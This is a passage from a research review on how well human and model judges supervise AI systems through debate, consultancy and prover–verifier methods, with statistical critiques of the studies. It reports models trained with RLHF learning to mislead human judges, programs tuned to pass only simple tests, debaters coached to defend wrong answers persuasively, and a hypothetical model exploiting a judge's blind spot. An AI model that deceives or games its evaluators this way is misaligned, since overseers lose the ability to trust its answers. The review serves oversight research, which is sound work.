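Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. The half who only talked to the model scored 69%, significantly below the model (*p* = 0.003). The other half first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-turn debate, and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score (*p* = 0.37). Adding the arguments did not improve scores significantly more than conversation alone.

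The model's original answer was wrong on one question per participant, or 192 times in total. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of these cases. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree with it. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. The remaining 12 included lucky guesses and mistakes in recording the answer. Questioning the model thus exposed about a fifth of its errors. But the overall score implies that participants also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers, which is why they scored lower than the model.

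Reading arguments for both sides made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis, people who read both sides were more accurate than the other group when the model was wrong (*p* < 0.001). If this result holds up, opposing arguments can help in the cases that matter most for supervision, but an average over mostly correct model answers will largely hide this benefit.

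The people who read both arguments were less well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Recchia and colleagues suggest this was because the other group deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right. Good calibration can therefore also come from deference, since someone who copies a reliable source and reports its known success rate will be well calibrated without examining any answers.

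### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. Recchia and colleagues then hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on the same four subjects, over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers recorded how likely each option seemed, read GPT-4's answer, and recorded their probabilities again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and gave a final judgement. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and the freelancers knew it was right most of the time but not always.

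Half of them also received a list of suggestions from GPT-4 on what to research when checking its answer. This group scored 73% and the others 74%, so neither beat GPT-4's 75%. Legal, medical and language experts later reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of these suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The freelancers' average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they read it and rose again after their research. It rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Several freelancers said they trusted GPT-4 more because they had found nothing to contradict it, and one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

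It can be reasonable to trust an answer more after looking for problems and finding none. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and their research would expose a wrong answer one time in five and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find no problem, they should become about 79% sure. But when they do expose a wrong answer, their confidence in it should drop to zero, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 63%. More generally, a person who weighs evidence correctly should on average lose confidence in false claims as they learn more, but the freelancers gained it. This supports the researchers' diagnosis of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. However, the diagnosis depends on only 12 wrong answers, and for some of those questions the easiest web pages to find may have been misleading.

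Neither better pay nor 20 minutes with the whole web removed the bias. In the second of the study's two waves, the researchers offered $15 for every correct answer and let people research for longer than 20 minutes. Few did, and confidence in wrong answers still rose. The study did not randomly assign research time, so it cannot show how accuracy would change with an hour per question. Judges outside their field can use extra time to collect support for the answer they have already read.

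Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but its results suggest that GPT-4's answers added little to what people could find for themselves. Seeing those answers may also have made mistakes harder for a supervisor to spot. If a person is right 73% of the time, GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 38% of two-option questions. When they agree, they will be right 89% of the time. A supervisor could use the disagreements to decide which answers to check, but many will disappear if the person reads GPT-4's answer first.

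Hiding an AI assistant's verdict can help raters. Jain and colleagues gave raters an AI assistant for the sentences on which the AI system was unsure. Raters relied on it too much when they could see its labels, explanations and confidence. When they saw only its search results and selected evidence, combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. But once raters had improved with practice, even the evidence no longer helped them.

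### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues selected judges by their beliefs about COVID-19, choosing 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. In each session, a judge marked a factual claim as true or false, read three rounds of argument, and then answered again. Two copies of GPT-4o argued in the debate sessions, and a single copy advised the judge in the consultancy sessions. The models had reference sources to cite, and judges could ask questions between rounds. There were 448 sessions of each kind, each lasting about 11 minutes.

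| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, than for sceptics, at 4.7 points, and the sceptics' result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). Debate itself helped both groups by about seven points, but they responded differently to consultancy. Mainstream judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 78% of sessions, compared with 67% for sceptics, and this more frequent agreement pulled their accuracy closer to 50%.

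The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, so their general outlook had little effect on most answers. Someone who strongly believes in masks could easily misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether debate can overcome a misleading worldview. A judge's first answer to a claim is a better guide to bias than their general outlook. The consultancy results show how often judges ended up agreeing with the consultant.

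| Consultant's answer | Same as the judge's first answer | Opposite to the judge's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong | 81% | 51% |

Judges barely distinguished good advice from bad when the consultant agreed with their first answer, but did better when it disagreed. Knowledge may explain part of this difference, since a judge contradicted by a wrong consultant must have had the right answer at first. Accuracy doesn't show whether a judge was knowledgeable or stubborn, because a judge who sticks with a lucky first guess gets the same score as one who recognizes that the consultant is wrong.

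Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%). Judges' confidence also tracked the truth more closely after debate. On the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335, where lower is better. Debate's score was only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by saying "50%" every time.

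### Judges who start out wrong

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a study in which prior beliefs had a much stronger effect on the answers. The study divided its 507 participants among five conditions, with 92 in ordinary debate and 80 in consultancy. The questions covered ten technologies and discoveries that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft.

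Each participant first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements that fitted those general views. In this example, the choices were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it had only funded exploratory research and given up. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, and randomly dropped some responses where the numbers were uneven.

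| Participants | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, general belief right | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, general belief wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028, after correction for multiple tests), and it probably did not come from confused people guessing again. Such guessing would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50%, but people who were right at first would have switched answers as often as people who were wrong. Instead, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one.

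The final accuracy is less impressive, at 53 right answers out of 92. A group tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in eleven. People who began with the wrong general belief improved most, but they still finished below 50%. Debate moved many people in the right direction but didn't make them reliable judges. The average gain also depends on what share of people start out wrong, and that share is hard to estimate for real supervisors. If everyone started with the right general belief, the expected gain would be about 8 points instead of 16.

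Consultancy did not improve accuracy, although it raised average confidence from 57% to 73%, the largest increase among the conditions with a single judge. The direct comparison with debate is less clear. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate, with a margin of error of about 15. The difference in how much accuracy changed was larger, about 19 points with a margin of about 17, but the consultancy group started ten points higher and had a smaller share of people with wrong general beliefs.

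A separate group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. For example, someone who read about the 1970s ban might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. This tested whether the debate had changed their general belief or only told them one answer. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transferred, partly because the final score was close to the one in ordinary debate. But the score was not significantly above chance (*p* = 1.0 after correction), and its plausible range was 49% to 67%. The two questions may also have differed in difficulty.

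Letting judges discuss a debate in small groups after reading it raised their average confidence from 66% to 71%, but accuracy stayed at about 62%. Combining independent votes looked more promising. After collecting individual answers, the researchers formed groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority vote. The accuracy of these votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

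The participants had no expertise in the topics, but the questions required little reasoning. Many depended on whether something exists or an event happened, so a debater could help by supplying a single fact. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. They acknowledge that the task is much simpler than the work supervisors will most need help with.

### Model judges on the same questions

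Language models benefited less consistently. Carro and colleagues gave the same kinds of debate to several models that already held beliefs about the questions.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

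Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so debate could help them little and could mislead them by making a false answer sound plausible. Human judges started with much lower accuracy and had more room to improve. Comparing improvements therefore doesn't show that people are better at weighing arguments. After debate, every model in the table except Gemma was still far more accurate than the people.

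To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also told models to hold a right or wrong general view. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy barely changed, from about 52% before debate to 51% after, but copies with the right view improved from 91% to 93%, while copies with the wrong view fell from 13% to 8%. GPT-5.2 also became more polarised. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either view, rising from 4% to 20% with the wrong one.

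Assigned beliefs are a doubtful substitute for real ones. The model had instructions to answer from a given perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, so when it kept the wrong answer, it may have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 views of their human judges, and its accuracy after debate was 78.5%, compared with 69.8% without a persona and 70.1% for the human judges. Although the model without a persona was about as accurate as the human judges, it matched their verdicts in only about two-thirds of the debates, and the persona did not noticeably change that share.

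## How judging conditions differ between the two lines of work

Debate researchers and prover–verifier researchers both report judge accuracy as a single percentage, but their judges did different tasks. The table compares the conditions in the five main human studies.

| Study | Time allowed | Source text | Sides heard | Was the wrong side trying to persuade? | Right answers | Feedback | Compared with |
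|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | 45 seconds | Nothing hidden | One solution | No | Half of the solutions | None | Other models' solutions |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds, then 30 to answer | Whole story | Two arguments | Yes, for a bonus | One of each pair | After each question | Story alone, or story and quotes |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Five minutes per judgement | Whole story | Two arguments, then replies | Yes, for a bonus | One of each pair | After each question | Story and quotes |
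| Michael and colleagues | No limit, but a penalty per round | Debaters' quotes | Two debaters | Yes | One of each pair | After each session | One adviser, right half the time |
| Khan and colleagues | No limit reported | Debaters' quotes | Two debaters | Yes, on instruction | One of each pair | In training only | One adviser, right half the time |

The contractors in the mathematics test and the debate judges worked under different conditions in almost every respect compared here, so comparing the percentages can't show which method is better. Some of these differences would change a judge's score even if the judge's skill stayed the same.

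### One side or two

A judge who compares two answers has an easier job than one who rules on a single answer, even if neither side rebuts the other. Signal detection theory can estimate how much easier. Psychologists use it to measure people's ability to distinguish two kinds of thing separately from their tendency to say yes.

Suppose each argument leaves the judge with an impression of its strength. Arguments for right answers make a stronger impression on average than arguments for wrong ones, but impressions of both kinds vary, so the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

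A judge who hears one argument accepts the answer if the impression is above some cut-off. An unbiased judge puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages and is right with probability

accuracy = Φ(*d′*/2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. A judge who hears both sides needs no cut-off and can simply pick the stronger argument. The difference between the two impressions averages *d′*, and because both impressions vary, its standard deviation is √2. The judge is therefore right with probability

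accuracy = Φ(*d′*/√2).

Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues scored 74% in consultancy and 84% in debate. In the study by Khan and colleagues, they scored 78% and 88%. A judge who scores 74% on single items has a *d′* of about 1.29 and would score 82% on pairs. A judge who scores 78% has a *d′* of about 1.54 and would score 86%. On this calculation, hearing a second side would account for about eight points of debate's ten-point advantage in each study, even without any gain from rebuttal.

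Correcting for bias removes even the remaining two points in the first of these studies. Judges there accepted about 88% of the human consultants' right answers and 40% of their wrong ones, so they were lenient. Sensitivity can be calculated from those two rates:

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(0.88) − Φ⁻¹(0.40) ≈ 1.43.

The predicted score on pairs is then 84%, the same as the judges actually achieved in debates.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. It assumes that impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, that a debater's argument is as informative as a consultant's, and that the judge's errors about the two sides are independent. The last two assumptions are doubtful.

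Each debater was limited to half as many words per turn as a consultant, so judges read the same total amount in both conditions but half as much from each side in a debate. Khan and colleagues added this rule in the sixth of their seven preliminary experiments to rule out longer transcripts as the reason debate was winning.

If every extra sentence gave the judge an independent piece of evidence, the judge's sensitivity (*d′*) would grow with the square root of an argument's length. Halving the length would then divide *d′* by √2, which would cancel the benefit of hearing two sides, and debate's whole ten-point lead would need another explanation, such as rebuttal or a better choice of evidence. Extra length probably helps, but by less than this, because the best quote in an argument is more informative than the tenth best. Human debaters also wrote less than their limits allowed. The averages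 that Michael and colleagues report imply that each debater wrote roughly 1,800 characters per session and each consultant about 4,000.

A judge's errors about the two sides may also be correlated. Someone who misunderstands the plot may, for the same reason, find the wrong argument strong and the right one weak, and comparing them will do little to correct this. If the correlation between the errors were −0.5, a judge who scored 74% on single items would reach only 77% on pairs. A judge who is too easily impressed overrates both arguments, and these errors cancel out in the comparison. With a correlation of +0.5, the same 74% judge would reach 90% on pairs.

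An experiment could separate the effect of reading both sides from the effect of rebuttal by showing some judges only the two opening statements and others a full debate of the same total length. The closest evidence comes from Khan and colleagues, whose model judges did best after one or two rounds. In the first round the debaters write simultaneously, so neither can answer the other. This suggests that reading both sides helped those judges more than rebuttal did, though people may respond differently.

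The same reasoning applies to the 45-second test. Kirchner and colleagues compare their set-up to consultancy, because the judge never sees both sides at once. Michael and colleagues made the same comparison about the prover–verifier games of Anil and colleagues, in which no second prover challenges the first. Under the simple assumptions, a contractor who correctly judged 80% of single solutions would pick the right solution from 88% of pairs. Judging solutions one at a time therefore makes the contractors look worse than debate judges of equal skill. On the other hand, the wrong solutions the contractors saw contained ordinary mistakes, whereas debate judges faced debaters trying to mislead them.

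The researchers sampled up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each model for every problem, so the materials for a paired test already exist. Showing judges both solutions together would make the results easier to compare with debate, but it would also make the task less like everyday supervision, where a person often receives one answer with no guarantee that a correct alternative is available.

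### When the time runs out

Experimenters who set a time limit must decide what to record when a judge has not finished. Kirchner and colleagues told contractors to guess from whatever they had read. In the single-turn debate study, Parrish and colleagues removed the story and arguments after 90 seconds, and marked the question wrong if the worker had not answered within another 30 seconds. In the two-turn study, judges answered on a slider that started at the midpoint, which meant abstaining.

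These rules can change the results considerably. Suppose half of the answers are right, and a judge runs out of time on one in five answers, whether right or wrong. When the judge finishes, they accept 85% of right answers and reject 85% of wrong ones.

| Rule for unfinished answers | False rejections | False acceptances | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge guesses at random | 22% | 22% | 78% |
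| Count as an error | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| Count as accepted | 12% | 32% | 78% |
| Count as rejected | 32% | 12% | 78% |

Counting unfinished answers as errors lowers accuracy by ten points compared with guessing. When right and wrong answers are equally common, accepting all unfinished answers or rejecting them all gives the same accuracy as guessing, but accepting them lets more wrong answers through and rejecting them turns more right ones away. If nine in ten answers were right, accepting the unfinished ones would give 86% accuracy and rejecting them 70%.

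People told to guess may not guess at random. A contractor who has read half of a solution and found no mistake will probably mark it correct, so the instruction may have much the same effect as automatically accepting solutions that judges don't finish reading. Another contractor may distrust anything too long to finish and mark it incorrect. Researchers could distinguish these habits by reporting how often judges ran out of time and giving the two error rates separately for those cases.

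*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on court cases that used automatic acceptance. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys check debt-collection cases against more than a dozen legal requirements. They spend about four minutes on each case, and the files average 55 pages.

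Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes, then judged 12 cases each, with ten minutes per case. They decided whether each case satisfied seven groups of requirements. One group worked alone, while another had an AI assistant that made a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the passages supporting it. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly than students working alone, and took 26% less time. They also caught 82% of the defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment, compared with 73% for students working alone, but this was a difference of one case because only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved such a defect. For a less serious defect, where the plaintiff had asked for more money than the original complaint allowed, the assistant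 raised the share caught from 61% to 94%, or from 11 cases to 17.

Under the timeout rule, a slow student could miss a defect without making a decision about it. The assistant could therefore help students catch more defects by letting them finish. This effect was probably small with a ten-minute limit, since students working alone spent about 49 seconds on each requirement, or just under six minutes per case. If the limit had been the four minutes that court staff spend, many of these students would have run out of time, and automatic acceptance would have hidden more defects. Worledge and colleagues likewise expect that a shorter limit might widen the gap in how many defects the two groups catch.

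The court study also shows that accuracy can be misleading when wrong answers are rare. On the most serious defects, students scored 81% alone and 90% with the assistant, but someone who approved every case without reading it would have scored 95%. The court itself came close to doing this in a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment. It rejected none on the requirements studied, although the researchers found that six had defects serious enough to bar judgment.

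Debate and prover–verifier researchers avoid this problem by making half of the answers right. But their judges expect, or soon learn, that errors are common. Someone supervising a system that is right 95% of the time may stop looking for errors, and none of the five studies in the opening table tested whether this happens.

An even split of right and wrong answers can also give judges a clue. A judge who knows that half of the answers are right and has just accepted six in a row has reason to doubt the seventh. Khan and colleagues therefore chose each consultant's answer at random and did not balance the total for each judge. To stop an uneven mix from distorting the results, they calculated accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants and averaged the two. Kirchner and colleagues balanced each contractor's mix but did not mention this in the instructions.

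### Choosing and training the judges

Most of the teams excluded some judges, and those who remained were usually better than the full group recruited. Kirchner and colleagues dropped four of their 75 contractors for performing no better than chance. If those four scored 50% and the others averaged 75%, keeping them would have lowered the overall average by only 1.3 points.

Parrish and colleagues screened workers more strictly in the single-turn study. They tested 400 crowdworkers on short reading passages and invited back the 249 who scored above 90%, of whom 194 took part. About one task in ten was a catch trial, a question that anyone paying attention should get right. In the conditions with quotes or arguments, for instance, the wrong answer came with material from a different question. Workers who scored below 60% on at least five catch trials were removed, which excluded 6.2%. Catch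 trials remove careless people, but they don't test whether the rest can judge a well-made argument.

For the two-turn study, the researchers kept the 16 best performers among 32 pilot judges. Some of them must have been lucky as well as skilled, so their pilot scores would overstate how well they could do later. The main experiment avoids this problem because it compares the judges' new answers with and without arguments.

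All these exclusions depend on an answer key. Khan and colleagues did not need one because they selected judges who agreed with one another and gave good explanations. This method could fail when most judges share a mistake. For example, if a false argument persuades eight of ten judges, the two who reject it will look unreliable.

The choice of judges also affects how debate compares with consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between judges in consultancy than in debate, mainly because some judges were much better than others at resisting consultants who argued for wrong answers. If the weakest judges are those whom dishonest consultants fool most easily, excluding them will raise accuracy more in consultancy than in debate. An experiment with carefully selected judges could therefore understate how much debate would help ordinary judges.

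Judges also improve with practice. In the single-turn study, workers gained about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, mostly after the first twenty. That gain is as large as some of the differences between conditions, but the researchers rotated workers through the conditions in a balanced order, so practice should have helped each about equally.

The mathematics contractors had little practice and no feedback. On average, each made about 213 judgements at 45 seconds apiece, which is less than three hours of judging. Their accuracy is therefore that of near-beginners, who may have repeated the same mistake throughout without knowing it.

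At the other extreme, Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every session and held regular meetings about debates that had gone wrong. Judges learned to ask a consultant for the text surrounding a quote, or to describe what might have happened if the other answer were right and see whether the consultant could disprove it. Consultants learned too, and one piece of advice for those defending a wrong answer was to appear cooperative when the judge grew suspicious. The researchers gave this feedback because they wanted to see how debate works when everyone plays well, and because they had time for only a few hundred sessions. They acknowledge that such feedback may not be available when AI systems are in use.

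Judges can learn from feedback to reason better, but they can also learn tricks that work only on particular debaters. An experimenter could tell which they had learned by testing experienced judges, without further feedback, on debaters they have never met.

Khan and colleagues trained their judges on 24 questions about magazine articles and showed them a score meant to reward honest statements of confidence. Many judges wrongly concluded that they could maximise the score by always claiming near-certainty. The researchers removed the score and had everyone spend an hour or two on a calibration game, in which people practise matching their confidence to how often they are right. The judges received no feedback on the hard questions, but they were experienced by the time of the main test, having also worked through seven batches of preliminary experiments.

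These groups resemble different kinds of future supervisor. The mathematics contractors are like workers who rate large volumes of AI output and rarely hear which ratings were wrong. Crowdworkers given a story and a time limit are like a user who has the relevant document open but little time to check it. Michael and colleagues' judges, many of whom had themselves argued for wrong answers, resemble a small team of specialist investigators. Khan and colleagues' procedure is the easiest for an AI developer to copy when no answer key exists, because it trains judges on easy questions and then relies on them for hard ones.

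The law students had a good checklist, while judges in the debate studies had nothing comparable. Worledge and colleagues suspect that the checklist helped even the students without an assistant, who caught far more of the defects than the court had. A supervisor's working methods may therefore matter as much as who the supervisor is.

### Many judgements of few questions

A large number of judgements can make a result look more certain than it is. The main test by Khan and colleagues produced 953 judgements, but they came from 21 people and covered only 47 questions. Some questions are harder than others, so judgements of the same question tend to be right or wrong together, and another one adds less information than a judgement of a new question would.

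Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Here *m* is the average number of judgements per question. The correlation *ρ* measures how much more alike two judgements of the same question are than two judgements of different questions. It is 0 if a judge is equally likely to be right on every question, and 1 if all judges of a given question get the same result. Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would provide the same amount of information.

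In this test *m* is 953/47, or about 20.3. The judges were right 83% of the time across all formats. The correlations below are assumed values, chosen to show how quickly the margin of error grows.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgements | Margin of error around 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 953 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 485 | ±3.3 points |
| 0.10 | 2.9 | 325 | ±4.1 points |
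| 0.20 | 4.9 | 196 | ±5.2 points |

Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 953 judgements to the equivalent of about a third as many independent ones. The researchers generated a new transcript for each judgement, which should keep the correlation lower than if everyone had read the same debate. This calculation leaves out the correlation between judgements by the same person.

The problem is smaller when researchers compare two formats using the same judges and questions. In this test, the average judge saw 45 of the 47 questions, each in only one format, and the researchers rotated the formats so that every question appeared in all of them. A hard question or a weak judge therefore lowers the scores for both debate and consultancy, and most of the effect cancels out in the difference between them.

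Using the same questions in both conditions doesn't cancel the effect of a question that suits one format better. Some stories may contain a decisive passage that only an opponent would reveal, and debate will have a large advantage on those questions. With 47 questions, a few such stories could noticeably affect the average, and recruiting more judges would not help. Differences between questions also don't cancel when each condition uses different ones, as happened when Khan and colleagues measured how people do with no help.

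Repeating the experiment with new questions is a better safeguard. The seven preliminary batches each used different questions, and the researchers also varied the debaters and the length limits. Accuracy in debates with finished transcripts ranged from 86% to 92% across these batches and the main test, and debate beat consultancy in every comparison. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of 47 questions, though it could still depend on the small group of judges.

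Michael and colleagues had the opposite balance, with about 1.5 human debates per question but only 19 participants. They tested for clustering by checking whether results varied less within a story or question than across the whole dataset, and found no clear evidence of it. But with so few debates per question, this check could easily miss a moderate correlation. In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues compared each judge's results across conditions, which removes differences in general ability. But this cannot make up for having so few judges, because the effect of reading arguments may also vary from person to person.

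Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements, so chance differences between contractors or problems were a much smaller concern. But the solutions they tested from the helpful prover all came from one series of training rounds. Training the same model again could produce solutions in a different style, which might be easier or harder to check. If each model received about 2,000 judgements, and judgements of solutions from the same training run had a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect would be about 21. Using more contractors could measure more precisely how legible that one model's solutions are, but measuring how reliably the method produces legible solutions would require more training runs, each tested on people.

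## Whether higher judge accuracy shows that a method works

An experiment may find that judges are more accurate with debate, or with solutions from a helpful prover. To conclude that the method would help people supervise more capable AI systems, researchers need four claims to hold:

- The method caused the gain in accuracy.
- The gain would also appear with other people, time limits and tasks.
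- The gain would also appear with systems much further above the judge's ability.
- The gain would survive training, in which models learn to produce whatever the judge accepts.

A single accuracy test can show what caused higher accuracy if researchers randomly assign judges or questions to the conditions and choose a fair comparison. Even then, only part of the method may be responsible. In the study by Arnesen and colleagues, a model judge read speeches for both answers from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so reading arguments for both answers mattered more than rebuttal.

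Researchers can test whether a method also works for other people and tasks by repeating the experiment with them. Debate has helped people judge questions about stories they couldn't read, claims about COVID-19 and statements about little-known technologies. Prover–verifier training has had one main human test, on a single collection of school word problems. To learn what happens as the gap in ability between systems and their judges grows, researchers need to test a series of increasingly capable systems. Khan and colleagues did this, mostly with model judges.

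A one-off test reveals least about training, because judge accuracy is an average and can hide rare failures that a model would find during training. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) distinguish a verifier's average error from its worst-case error. Soundness concerns the worst case. They also prove that, for some problems, the players can reach an equilibrium of Anil and colleagues' game without arriving at a valid proof system.

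Suppose a judge accepts 88% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, except that one wrong answer in 100 has a feature that always convinces the judge. The false acceptance rate is then 12.9%, which an ordinary test could not distinguish from 12%. But if a model learned to give only wrong answers with that feature, the judge would accept all of them, while accepting only 88% of the answers from a model that was always right. Training on this judge's verdicts would therefore reward wrong answers of this kind more than right ones.

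### The case for trusting the results

Kirchner and colleagues trained their prover to convince a small verifier model, yet its solutions also became easier for people to judge over successive rounds. This wasn't guaranteed, since the prover could have learned a style that suited only the verifier. A small language model and a person with 45 seconds have little in common, so a feature of the solutions themselves, such as spelling out each step, probably helped both.

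This result is also some evidence about training, because people could still judge the prover's solutions after it had trained for several rounds to get a verifier to accept them.

Tests with human judges can also rule out methods. If people with a story's key passages in front of them cannot use a debate to find the right answer, there is little reason to expect them to use one about research they don't understand. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working on future systems, and that 90% of methods that will work pass a present-day test, as do 40% of methods that won't work. A pass would raise the chance to 49%, and a failure would lower it to 7%.

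The 90% figure may be too high, because a good method can fail a badly designed test. Debate failed with people in 2022 and succeeded a year later under different conditions. It may also show no benefit until the debaters are trained, and most experiments have used debaters that weren't trained to debate. If a good method passed only 60% of the time, a failure would lower the probability that the method is good from 30% to 22%, which is too small a drop to justify abandoning it.

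Supporters can also make the more modest claim that the gap between judge and system would stay fairly small, even for stronger systems, if each generation of models judged the next. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that developers may take this approach. But people would then directly judge only the first generation, so we would learn little about later generations from evidence about human judges.

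### Training models to win people's approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model to win approval affects human judgement. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and solve programming problems, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training.

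Human ratings were too expensive to use during training, so the researchers used substitutes. For the stories, they tried one model trained on the human verdicts in Khan and colleagues' study and another trained on user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A pilot had shown that human evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

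The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes and the text of the story, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Nobody knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after training |
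|---|---|---|
| Stories, model of Khan and colleagues' judges | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, model of Chatbot Arena users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but readers approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, readers ended up less accurate than a coin toss. A test before the models were trained would have shown that these readers caught 59% of wrong answers, but after training they caught 35% under the same time limit.

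The student judges worked at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem.

The story readers used their full three minutes both before and after training. At an average reading speed, that is enough time to read about 700 words of a much longer text. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their results don't show how many of these answers would have fooled someone with an hour.

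Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on how ordinary the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they inspected the code and found that it cut the stories short. By their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The models that supplied the reward saw no story, so the reward could not depend on whether an answer was correct. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In the programming task, the code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

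Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in the setting based on Chatbot Arena, one of the three. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and its rater. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the rater, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The original study's first author told them that the rater had no story because Khan and colleagues' judges had none either, but those judges had verified quotations to work from.

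The human results still show how poorly people judged these particular answers under time pressure. They are much weaker evidence that standard training produces such answers, because a competent developer would let the model read the story. The experiment more closely resembles a case where neither the model nor its rater can find out what is true, so the model is rewarded only for sounding plausible. Researchers expect future supervisors to have the same difficulty as the rater, but they expect future models to know more than this one did.

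Wen and colleagues tested ordinary training, without debate. Supporters of debate reply that an opponent would have exposed the wrong answers, but that would happen only if the opponent could find the flaws in them.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A method can raise judges' average accuracy and still leave a dishonest strategy that usually wins. In 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles before judges who did not know the subject. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) why they stopped measuring small improvements over a baseline. They wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, so they aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

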